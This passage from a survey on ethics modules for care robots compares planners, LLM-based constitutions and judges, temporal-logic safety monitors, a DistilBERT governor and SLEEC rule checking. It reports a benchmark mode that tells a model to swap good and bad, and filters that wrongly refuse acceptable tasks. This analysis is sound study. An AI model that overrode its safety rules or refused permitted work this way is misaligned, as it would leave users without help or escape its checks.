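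The second and fifth rows are identical because the cautious exemplars drive at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest way to avoid the forbidden states. A passenger couldn't tell which of the two theories the car was using. In the last row, the performance loss on trip 2 is more than three times the loss on trip 3, so an operator can't judge from one trial run how much a theory will reduce performance.

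In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car meet a set of moral requirements. The car could never drive fast in heavy traffic, and it could drive fast in light traffic, or at the speed limit in heavy traffic, at most once on average. When the experts wrote these requirements as duties, every policy was optimal and had exactly one violation. When they adjusted the reward instead, most policies were too slow or broke the requirements. Writing duties took them 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 minutes for adjusting the reward.

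Seven people is a small sample, and the requirements suited the duty constraint, which is a limit on an average. Under this constraint, the best policy may make some choices at random. In one simulation, the car chose randomly between normal and high speed on its first road. A planner that only maximises reward never needs to choose at random, so it may have no policy that averages exactly one violation. Still, reward designers do make this kind of mistake, and a written limit is easier to check than a penalty tuned by trial and error.

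A more basic problem is that there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. The ban on being undressed with the curtains open is an example. A user may start undressing at any moment, so while the curtains are open, every action, even closing them, has some small chance of leading to the forbidden state. The robot can comply only by never opening the curtains, and if they are already open when it starts work in the morning, it can't comply at all. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable. They tell developers to reconsider its moral implications and then perhaps change the task model or the ethical settings, if that is safe. They also suggest handling disagreement between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy several frameworks at once, but this makes an unrealizable system more likely.

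A result of "no solution" is useful to an engineer during design because it reveals a conflict before anyone installs the robot. But a robot already in someone's home still has to do something, so the least bad policy would be more useful than none.

### An interface for moral theories

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, and their planner always returns the least objectionable policy it can find. It also has the clearest published interface for connecting a moral theory to a planner. Their model, a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, has states, actions and probabilities like an ordinary Markov decision process, but it replaces the single reward with a set of "moral considerations". Each consideration has five parts, shown here for a theory that counts deaths and for a duty not to steal.

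| Part | Purpose | Utility | Duty not to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of moral worth | The kind of value the planner stores | A number | "Violated" or "not violated" |
| Judgement function | Gives the worth of one step | −10 for each death | "Violated" if the step is a theft |
| Aggregation rule | Combines possible results, their probabilities and what follows | Average weighted by probability | "Violated" if any possible result is a violation |
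| Preference relation | Ranks two values | Higher is better | "Not violated" is better |
| Consistency test | Decides whether two values count as the same | They differ by less than a tiny amount | They are equal |

The planner improves its estimates in rounds. It uses the consistency test to detect when a round no longer changes them, and can then stop.

The planner uses only these five parts, so worth can be a number, a yes-or-no value or something richer. An engineer who thinks the duty is too strict could replace "violated" with the expected number of thefts without changing the planner. The judgement function still depends on the facts in the model's states.

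The aggregation rule must also rank one plan above another if its first step is better and what follows is better too. A limit of three refusals a day breaks this requirement, because three refusals in the morning and three in the afternoon are each acceptable alone but not together. A daily counter like the one in the curtain rule avoids this, but it makes the planning problem larger.

In this design, a moral theory consists of one or more considerations and a rule for comparing policies. Stakeholders rank the theories and can give several the same rank.

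### Whether Hal should steal the insulin

Kolker and colleagues explain the design with a dilemma from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. Each hour he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

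Each death counts −10. The size of this number matters once a theory also counts smaller harms, because it fixes how many of them equal a death. Stealing now has an expected utility of

0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

If Hal waits an hour and then steals if he is still alive, the result is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. If he waits both hours, it is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0.6 × (−10) = −8.4.

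| Policy | Hal survives | Carla survives | Expected utility | Duty not to steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | 75% | 75% | −5 | Violated |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 30% | 90% | −8 | Violated |
| Wait both hours | 16% | 100% | −8.4 | Not violated |

The planner first discards every policy that is worse than another on at least one consideration and better on none. It discards waiting an hour and then stealing, because stealing now has a higher utility and both violate the duty. Hal should steal now if utility ranks above the duty, but if the duty ranks first, he should wait, although he will probably die.

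If the two theories rank equally, the planner uses a method that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, had already turned it into a procedure for single actions. They use Hansson's example of a choice between taking an apple and tossing a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, but can still defend the choice because the chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. A person who takes the apple can't defend that choice as well. The method evaluates the decision in this way from the standpoint of each possible outcome. It counts only flaws in the decision as regret, so a person may feel regret where the method finds none.

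An outcome counts as regrettable under a theory if another policy could have led to a better outcome by that theory and also had better prospects beforehand. The planner adds up the probabilities of the regrettable outcomes for each theory and picks the policy with the lowest total.

Applied to Hal's two remaining policies, this gives:

- If he waits, he dies with a probability of 84%. Stealing had the higher expected utility and might have saved both people, so each of these outcomes is regrettable under the utility theory. Waiting never violates the duty, so the total is 0.84.
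- If he steals, no outcome is regrettable under the utility theory, because waiting had worse prospects. Every outcome is regrettable under the duty, because he could have avoided the theft. The total is 1.

So Hal should wait. The score used to settle the tie counts how often a theory gives cause for regret but ignores how serious the matter is. If each death counted −1,000 instead of −10, the totals would still be 0.84 and 1. Even if waiting meant certain death, it would only score the same as stealing. The number of theories also matters, since a second duty, against entering a house without permission, would raise the total for stealing to 2.

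The 2023 procedure has the same tendency. In its main example, a university library's software can use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student the night before a test. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, so a theory that values only passing favours making it. Adding an equally ranked rule against misusing personal data reverses the choice, because every outcome of the recommendation breaks that rule. Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible theories can produce the drawbacks of both.

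### Results from a larger version

For the experiments, Kolker and colleagues made the story more detailed. Each step lasts ten minutes, and the delivery comes after 200 minutes. At each step without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. Hal also has a 20% chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. He can leave money for her. The researchers also split the utility theory into one for Hal's welfare and one for Carla's.

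When Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally, Hal steals the insulin and the regret score is 0.109. When his welfare ranks first, he steals it and the score is 0. When hers ranks first, he has to stay at home, because no risk to her is acceptable. The results suggest that the 0.109 comes from outcomes in which Carla dies, since it is close to her 11% chance of dying and falls to 0 when her welfare ranks below Hal's. The researchers suggest instead that it comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway.

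Adding an equally ranked duty not to steal raises the score to 0.237, but Hal still steals, whereas the same duty made him wait in the small example. The increase of 0.128 equals 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, which is presumably the chance that he escapes arrest and survives two steps. Hal usually dies before he can take the insulin, so the theft rarely happens and adds little to the score. The duty therefore has less influence when the theft is likely to fail, which is odd for a rule meant to be absolute. If the theory allows theft with compensation, Hal leaves the larger sum of money and the score is 0.147.

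The planner found these answers in 52 to 77 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. The problem had only 286 combinations of state and time step, and the final comparison involved at most eight policies. The search is meant to skip unpromising states, but it still examined about 85% of the combinations in the runs without a task cost and 95% in one run with a task cost. The researchers expect time and memory to grow exponentially, because a policy can have an exponential number of possible histories and the planner compares them all. They recommend it for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. For example, an engineer could use it to work out in advance what a robot should do about the curtains, but not to plan a whole day of care.

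A second version of the model adds an ordinary goal and a budget. Without them, a robot using a moral theory that favors generosity might never finish its work. In the paper's example, an investment system gives to charity until the company is bankrupt. A care robot could similarly keep comforting its user and never fetch the medicine. The planner considers only policies whose expected cost stays within the budget, and from those with the lowest regret score it chooses the one with the lowest expected cost.

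### Other ways to settle a disagreement

Ranking theories is easy to explain, but the top-ranked theory always determines the choice, even when the options differ only slightly by its standard. If Carla's welfare ranks first, a small risk to her outweighs Hal's almost certain death. An alternative is to give each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how confident people are that the theory is right.

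Multiplying scores by credences doesn't solve the problem on its own, because the duty not to steal doesn't determine how large the penalty for a theft should be. Suppose the utility theory has a credence of 0.7 and the duty has 0.3. In the two-hour version, stealing is better by 3.4 points of utility, which becomes 2.38 after weighting. If the penalty for a theft is 7 points, it becomes 2.1 after weighting and Hal steals. If the penalty is 9 points, it becomes 2.7 and he waits.

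Ecoffet and Lehman used voting instead in 2021. According to Kolker and colleagues, the system trains a voter for each theory to cast votes from a limited budget at every step, with credences expressing how much each theory matters. The budget keeps a theory from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers. But each voter still needs its theory's preferences as utilities, and in their 2023 paper Kolker and colleagues say the system has trouble comparing theories that give scores with theories that only permit or forbid. Someone also has to choose the credences, and few care home staff could say they are 70% confident in utilitarianism, even though they can probably say that privacy matters more than convenience.

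Dennis and Fisher propose an arbiter with specialised components for gathering evidence. It helps when the disagreement is really about facts, such as who can see in, whether the user is upset or whether a refusal would be rude. If the moral theories themselves conflict, the arbiter needs a rule for choosing between them, such as a ranking, but Dennis and Fisher don't say what that rule should be. They hadn't yet built the system when they described it.

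They do suggest that the robot may need to find out more before it decides, a step the planners above lack. Their example is a home robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and, if so, doesn't interfere again. A dressing robot could tell the user that people outside can see in, ask whether to open the curtains anyway, and accept the answer. This is probably better than any formula for many household conflicts, provided the user can answer.

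*Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) proposes a robot with several ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's duties. When these recommend different actions, a simulated emotion such as empathy determines which framework the robot follows. The robot would calculate its level of empathy by subtracting a threshold from how strongly the situation calls for empathy, then scaling the result. This imitates how people let emotions influence their moral decisions, but it isn't clear why a user being upset should make Kant's theory more or less correct.

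*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes a simpler design. Someone selects the framework in advance, and moral emotions remain a future extension. The robot, a Nao, watches an older adult practise sorting pills and decides whether to give honest feedback or false encouragement. Each framework is a set of cases that the researchers built from surveys, so the robot doesn't reason from a theory. The researchers collected 100 responses online for ordinary people's views and used responses from 22 ethics experts for five formal frameworks.

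Two facts describe each situation: whether the person is doing acceptably or poorly, and whether they are calm or frustrated. The robot looks up the closest case in the selected framework and picks an action at random, using the probabilities that case gives. In the researchers' example, the robot is using the utilitarian cases when a calm user who has been doing acceptably makes a mistake. The robot draws "deceive" and performs a happy gesture.

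This lets an engineer change the ethics just by loading another set of cases, and people who disagree with a case can see which survey answers it came from. But because the draw is random, the same mistake may get praise one day and a correction the next. Kolker and colleagues excluded random policies from their planner partly because chance arguably has no place in ethical decisions, and inconsistent feedback gives a user who is trying to learn a practical reason to agree.

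The researchers had not yet tested the design with people when they described it. They say they can add more facts to the cases, and the pill-sorting task needs at least one more, because the robot doesn't consider which pill the user has put in the wrong place. False praise is much more dangerous with a heart drug than with a vitamin.

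## Modules that ask a language model to judge an action

Formal rules, penalties and stored cases all require someone to turn an ethical concern into a form that ordinary software can process. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, accepts the rules in plain English. The module sends it the rules, a description of the scene and the proposed action, and gets back a verdict:

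```
rules in English + description of the scene + proposed action
   → language model → "allowed" or "rejected", with a reason
```

For the dressing robot, the rules might be "Do what the user asks, but don't expose them to people outside." The description might be that the user is sitting on the bed in a towel and the window faces the street. Nobody has to define "undressed" in advance, and it matters less if the camera software reports "skin visible" instead, because the model can usually connect the two. A care home would only have to replace the document containing the rules to change the robot's ethics.

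### AutoRT's robot constitution

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), an early example from Google DeepMind, describes a system that collected training data for robots. Over seven months, 53 robots made 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, described the images from a robot's camera. A language model then proposed tasks and, given a second prompt, either assigned each task to a method of control or rejected it with a reason.

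Both prompts contained a "robot constitution" that began with a modified version of Asimov's three laws. The team removed the clause about harm through inaction. They also ranked the robot's self-protection above obedience, because people might ask for tasks that would damage the robot. Other rules banned tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical devices, and some accounted for the robot having only one arm and being unable to lift anything heavier than a book.

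This document bans every task that involves a human, so a dressing robot couldn't use it. Deleting that rule wouldn't be enough, because nothing else in the text concerns privacy. Without a privacy rule, the verdict on the curtains would depend on whether the model classified exposure as an injury.

In one test, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 of 259 proposed tasks to be unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of the 31, or 55%, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all meant for a person to perform by remote control, and that person refused them.

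A harder test used five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. The table gives the share of tasks that were safe and feasible.

| Prompt that proposed the tasks | No filter | Filter without the constitution | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged unsafe tasks | 27% | 26% | 87% |
| Contained no rules | 18% | 15% | 57% |
| Contained the constitution | 70% | 67% | 83% |

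The filter achieved nothing without the constitution's written rules. With them, it caught 34 of 36 bad tasks from the first prompt but only 10 of 15 from the last. The first prompt had asked for tasks that are easy to recognise as bad, such as poking a person with a pen. The bad tasks from the last prompt had already got past the same rules once, so a second check was less likely to stop them.

AutoRT had other safeguards besides its constitution. Each robot had a physical stop button and paused if the force on its joints exceeded a limit. A supervisor had to keep all the robots in sight unless a barrier surrounded the workspace, and staff removed dangerous objects beforehand. According to The Independent's *Google reveals new 'robot constitution'*, Google acknowledged that it couldn't count on the models alone for safety. These measures work even when the model's verdict is wrong, but they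 protect against physical harm, not loss of privacy, such as when a motor opens a curtain and exposes someone to the street.

### Constitutions generated from pictures

While the AutoRT team wrote its rules by hand, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used models to write theirs in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested adding something hazardous, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The vision-language model then invented situations for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each situation, and rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

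Another program merged the rules into a constitution, adding only those that covered something new and caused no ethical conflict. In a final step, a model looked for a case where a rule would give the wrong result, amended the rule and repeated the search. When the researchers applied this step to Asimov's first law, its ban on injuring people became a requirement to minimise harm, so that a robot could perform surgery.

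One of the generated constitutions has a rule to follow instructions carefully and, five rules later, a rule to respect the privacy of others, but it doesn't rank them. If an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, the two rules conflict and the model has to decide which takes priority. Townsend and colleagues put that decision in writing by ordering their defeaters.

To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark from the altered pictures, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model judged whether an instruction violated the constitution, and the team compared its answers with 1,140 human labels. They also ran the test in a "reversed" mode, where the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

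| Rules | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, not amended | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% is an average of the two modes, and a model without rules is bound to do badly in the reversed one. In normal use, the gain was about four percentage points. That comparison is still uneven, because the model without a constitution had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider a more ambiguous question. They also compared 339 constitutions on the same benchmark, so part of the best one's lead is probably due to luck. A set of 32 generated rules scored lower than having no rules.

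The reversed mode is more useful as a test of whether the document determines the verdict. The two-line constitution had the highest normal score in the table but lost more than 27 points in reversed mode, so most of the ethical judgment came from the model. A care home that replaced this text with another short, general one might notice little change in the robot. The 128 amended rules did much better in reversed mode, but they ran to about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use, and few care homes could review one that long. A set of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, which looks like a better compromise between performance and length.

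A document's effect also depends on the model. On the questions about injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. An operator who upgrades the model therefore also changes the ethics module, even if the rules stay the same.

In live trials over video, the system correctly rejected using a knife on a hand. It also rejected cutting a banana, because its constitution protected fragile items. It rejected cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers count the banana decision as a failure but regard whether to cut the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

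### Whether models follow a rule they can see

Newer tests focus on whether a model can apply a given rule to a particular scene. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote a robot's limits into the prompt, such as a maximum weight of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked the model to look at a picture and point to objects the robot could handle. Pointing to a single forbidden object counted as a violation. Across 164 pictures, the models violated the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury from written descriptions of danger 92.3% of the time on average. With video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower and Claude's was 27% lower.

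This is a serious weakness for a module that has to judge a scene. Even with the rule that a robot shouldn't expose an undressed person, a model may fail to detect from the camera image that the person is undressed. Every model in the test had the rule in its prompt, so the results don't show how much including it helped.

Training can reduce the problem. The researchers trained a Gemini model for robots on 200 examples that listed every object in the picture, marked whether each one met the rule, and then gave an answer. It then had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared, and its reasoning was half as long.

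In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a new generation of robot models and a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google reports in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) that the new model halted a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. The company compares the model's safety scores with those of its predecessor and competing models, but this comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of written rules.

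The design also uses one model to plan the task and enforce the safety constraints, rather than leaving enforcement to a separate module. Sermanet and colleagues had proposed an independent "safety brain" between the planner and the robot's body, but they didn't build the full system.

Outside researchers have pointed out gaps in these tests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that no benchmark yet times the whole response on a real robot, from danger to intervention. *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own compliance scheme, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't show whether a model understands hazards. Of its 1,632 tasks, 540 follow events over time.

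### Translating English into temporal logic

A language model can instead be used only to translate each English rule into a formula that conventional software enforces. These systems often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) describes a monitor of this kind. Software converts each formula into an automaton, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. The monitor uses the automaton to track the robot's actions and stops the robot if the next action would lead to an unsafe state. It can report to the user, and to a language model planning the task, which rule the action would have broken, so that the model can try something else. Once the translation is done, the same facts always produce the same verdict.

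The translation itself is easy to get subtly wrong. Suppose a carer writes "Keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed." A translator could produce any of these formulas:

```
1. always (undressed → not curtainsOpen)
2. always (undressed → not OpenCurtain)
3. always (undressed → always not curtainsOpen)
```

Here "curtainsOpen" describes the state of the curtains and "OpenCurtain" is the robot's action. The first formula expresses what the carer meant. The second stops the robot from opening the curtains while the user is undressed, but lets it undress the user when the curtains are already open. The third requires the curtains to stay closed forever after the user first undresses. All three are valid formulas, and the monitor would enforce whichever one it was given.

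Rules such as "keep the curtains closed until the user is dressed" are a reason to consider temporal logic, because SLEEC's grammar has no "until". But the standard "until" in temporal logic also requires that the user eventually gets dressed. The monitor in *Plug in the Safety Chip* accepts a finished run only if it ends in an accepting state, so the robot couldn't properly end its work while the user was still in a nightgown. A weaker "until" drops this requirement. The English sentence doesn't make clear which version the carer wants, because most people never have to think about the difference.

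Temporal logic also expresses less than English. A translator can't usefully translate "be tactful" unless someone first decides which observable events count as tactless.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents built on language models. Its system, Agent-C, translates rules from a small formal language into first-order logic and restricts the model's output as the model generates it. The paper reports 100% conformance and no harm on its benchmarks, and finds that language models can write the formal rules from plain-language policies. Conformance here means agreement with the formal rule, so a robot following the third curtain formula would also conform perfectly, even though it would leave its user in the dark.

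Even so, a mistranslation is easier to deal with than a bad verdict from a model that judges each action separately. The mistranslation stays in one place, so an engineer can find it before the robot starts work. Language models can also help repair faulty formal rules.

### The DistilBERT governor

The governor for robot arms in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* uses a language model without any written rules. DistilBERT, a small model for processing text, takes a description of a task and estimates the probability p that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

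```
R = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × U + 0.2 × V
```

U is the uncertainty, one minus the larger of the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". V is the variance of those two probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. Otherwise, it carries out the task. The paper gives no value for the threshold.

The researchers trained the model on part of ETHICS, a collection of sentences about morally acceptable and unacceptable everyday actions, and held back a fifth of them for validation. The model's results were:

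| Correct label | Model answered "acceptable" | Model answered "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The model's accuracy was 73%, compared with 54% for answering "acceptable" every time. It missed 33% of the unacceptable actions and raised a false alarm for 22% of the acceptable ones. The paper describes the governor as a conservative safety filter, but such a filter should have a higher false-alarm rate than miss rate.

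These figures are for moral sentences, not robot actions. The tests with a robot arm used simulated task descriptions, and the governor has no camera. The sentence "open the curtains" is harmless by itself, so the governor would need to receive "open the curtains while the user is undressed" to detect a problem. Another part of the robot would already have to detect that the user is undressed and identify that as relevant.

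The formula is also less sophisticated than it looks. With only two classes, the variance is largest when the model is most certain, whichever answer it gives. The paper reports scores up to 0.67, which are possible only if V is the sample variance, 2 × (p − 0.5)². The score then breaks down as follows:

| p | 0.6 × p | 0.2 × U | 0.2 × V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
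| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If the model is certain that an action is safe, the action still gets a risk of 0.10. The uncertainty term varies in the opposite direction, so the two terms together always add between 0.075 and 0.10. Because R rises whenever p rises, any threshold on R is equivalent to a cut-off on p, and the governor could make exactly the same decisions without U and V. A threshold of 0.40, for instance, stops the arm when p reaches 50%.

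The curtain example treated a missed danger as ten times as bad as a needless stop, which gave a cut-off of 1/11. That cut-off corresponds to a score of about 0.14. The scores of the routine tasks peak between 0.10 and 0.15, so it would probably stop some of them.

The model's probabilities are doubtful. During training, its loss, a measure of error that is highest for confident mistakes, fell below 0.05 on the training sentences but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the validation sentences. Answering "50%" every time would give a loss of 0.69. Late in training, the model was therefore often confident and wrong, and an uncertainty term can't flag such mistakes. The researchers acknowledge the overfitting and plan to add vision and tests on real robots.

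The paper also says it will derive formal conditions that would guarantee compliance, but it derives none. The only symbolic part of the governor is the comparison with the threshold. Changing the governor's ethics would require collecting new sentences and retraining the model, so it is poorly suited to a pluggable design.

### Broad coverage and its price

Language models are attractive mainly because they can judge cases nobody wrote down. Townsend and colleagues had to think of darkness and high floors before they could add exceptions for them. A language model that receives "it is night, the lamps are off and the flat is on the ninth floor" may well conclude that opening the curtains exposes nobody. The generated constitutions offer some evidence of this breadth, because rules drawn only from altered photographs also improved some scores on questions about hospital injuries.

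Engineers who use a language model give up the ability to prove how the module will behave, because they can test only a sample of the endless descriptions it might receive. The curtain rule has just four combinations of clothing and distress, so they can check them all. Ahn and colleagues warn that putting an instruction in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

Language models can also be too slow. SLEEC@run.time evaluated its rules in less than 2 milliseconds, whereas a language model has to process the constitution and the scene, and takes longer still if it reasons before answering. Jindal and colleagues found that such reasoning reduced violations, especially in smaller models, but smaller, faster models generally scored lower than large ones. A user can wait a few seconds for a good answer about opening the curtains, but the robot has to respond faster if the user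 is slipping off the bed.

Verdicts may also be hard to repeat, since they can change when someone rewords the request or the supplier updates the model. Engineers can guard against updates by keeping the same model version and settings, but rewording can still change the verdict.

For a dressing robot, it seems sensible to let fixed rules decide the cases people have already settled and to use a language model for the rest. The fixed rules should take precedence, so that the model can add refusals but never override one the rules have made. This would limit the harm when the model wrongly approves an action, although too many refusals would also be a problem. AutoRT's filter rejected 28 of 228 acceptable tasks, about one in eight. An office robot collecting data can move on to another task, but a dressing robot that wrongly refuses could leave someone without the help they depend on. When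 only the language model rejects an action, the robot should probably explain the concern and ask the user before it refuses.

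## How a rule set is checked before it is installed

Engineers can prove some things about written rules, whereas they can only test a language model on a sample of cases. A care home choosing a rule set for its dressing robot would want to know whether the rules contradict each other, whether the module's software follows them, and whether they are good rules for its residents. Engineers can use logic to check for contradictions, as long as the formal version of the rules means what the writers meant. They can also prove that the module follows its rules, but only within a model of the world that they have built. Nobody can prove that the rules are good, but some checks help people judge them by revealing consequences the writers hadn't thought of.

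### Five faults in a rule set

LEGOS-SLEEC checks SLEEC rules for five well-formedness issues, which are faults detectable by logic alone. It treats a rule set as a filter on traces, which are timed records of what happens and what is true at each moment. A trace passes if it breaks no rule.

A rule has a vacuous conflict if no trace can trigger it and still pass. Feng and colleagues give this pair:

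```
when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
  then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

when OpenCurtainRequest
  then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any user asks. Only the first rule has a vacuous conflict, because every request that triggers it also triggers the ban, while the robot can still obey the ban when an undressed user asks.

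A situational conflict arises only after a particular sequence of events. The full curtain rule contains one, because it requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, but forbids opening them for 30 minutes when an undressed, calm user asks. Suppose a dressed user asks at 8:00 and the robot is busy. The user starts to undress and asks again at 8:05. The robot must now open the curtains by 8:30 and must not open them before 8:35. It has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. The conflict would not have arisen if the robot had opened the curtains at 8:01, so a person reading the rules could easily miss it.

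*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a system that monitors patients' vital signs. While the system is tracking a patient outdoors, the patient's new consent settings take effect and no longer allow the tracking. Stopping it, however, would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient. LEGOS-SLEEC identified the two conflicting rules but could not determine which should give way, though consent seems the obvious choice.

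A rule is redundant if removing it allows no additional traces. Suppose the robot must signal the curtain motor as soon as a dressed user asks, and the curtains must open within 20 minutes of the signal. A separate rule that they must open within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. If someone later changes the 20 minutes to 40, the separate rule matters again, so deleting a redundant rule isn't always wise.

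A rule set is over-restrictive if some behaviour the robot is meant to show appears in no trace that satisfies the rules. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although its designers want it to stay for at least 30. Changing the 15 minutes to 25 would satisfy the check, which requires only one trace where the robot stays that long. But in every such trace, the robot waits more than five minutes before it calls for help.

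Finally, a rule set is insufficient if the robot can obey every rule and still do something that people have listed as a concern. For the curtains, the concern might be:

```
exists OpenCurtain and underDressed and not highlyDistressed
```

The full curtain rule doesn't prevent this. In the shortest trace that shows the problem, the robot opens the curtains without being asked, and no rule applies because every rule begins with a request. An engineer could add a rule that when the curtains open on an undressed, calm user, they do not open. The robot can't trigger this rule without breaking it, so LEGOS-SLEEC would report a vacuous conflict, even though the rule is meant to make that event impossible.

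People can also state a concern wrongly. The published example defines the "privacy concern" as a request from a user who is not undressed, so the tool reports a concern about a dressed user whose curtains open on request.

People need to fix conflicts first, because a conflict can hide other faults. If no passing trace contains a request from a dressed user, the insufficiency check can't find anything wrong with how the robot treats such requests, so contradictory rules can look safer than consistent ones.

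### From a rule to a readable diagnosis

A satisfiability checker takes a set of formulas and either finds a case where all of them are true or proves that there is none. LEGOS-SLEEC translates each rule into a version of first-order logic, which can express statements about "every request" and "some opening". It then adds one more statement, which depends on the fault it is checking for.

| Fault | What the tool asks for | There is a fault if |
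|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A passing trace that triggers the rule | None exists |
| Redundancy | A trace that breaks this rule but none of the others | None exists |
| Over-restriction | A passing trace with the desired behaviour | None exists |
| Insufficiency | A passing trace with the unwanted behaviour | One exists |
| Situational conflict | A history with no violation so far, in which a rule applies but other rules already block its response | One exists |

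For the pair of rules with the vacuous conflict, the proof is short:

1. A dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened at time t.
2. By the upper rule, they open at some time between t and t + 30.
3. By the ban, they don't open at any time between t and t + 40.
4. Any time between t and t + 30 also lies between t and t + 40, so steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

The checker records which earlier steps each step of the proof depends on. LEGOS-SLEEC uses this record to trace the contradiction back to the original rules and highlight the triggers, responses and deadlines that produced it. It leaves conditions the proof didn't use unmarked, so the reader knows that changing them won't remove the contradiction.

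For a situational conflict, the tool also prints the history. Its report on the two requests at 8:00 and 8:05 would look roughly like this:

```
Situational conflict under situation:
  at 8:00  OpenCurtainRequest  (underDressed = false)
  at 8:05  OpenCurtainRequest  (underDressed = true,
                                highlyDistressed = false)
For rule:
  when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed and not highlyDistressed
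    then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
Because of the following rule:
  when OpenCurtainRequest and (not underDressed or highlyDistressed)
    then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

A nurse or a lawyer can follow this without knowing any logic. Early versions were harder to read because they listed every measure at every moment, and a typical system had about 25 measures. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the list to the measures that the conflicting rules mention. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer then tried both versions, and each resolved conflicts faster with the shorter reports. The psychologist's time fell from 6.27 to 2.49, presumably in minutes. But each person worked on a different system with each version, and the new version also completed words as they typed, so the speedup can't be attributed to the shorter reports alone.

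The situational check looks for rules whose own response is blocked. Feng and colleagues say it leaves out "transitive" conflicts, in which nothing blocks the response directly. A clean report on situational conflicts is therefore weaker evidence than a clean report on vacuous ones.

### What the checks found in 233 rules

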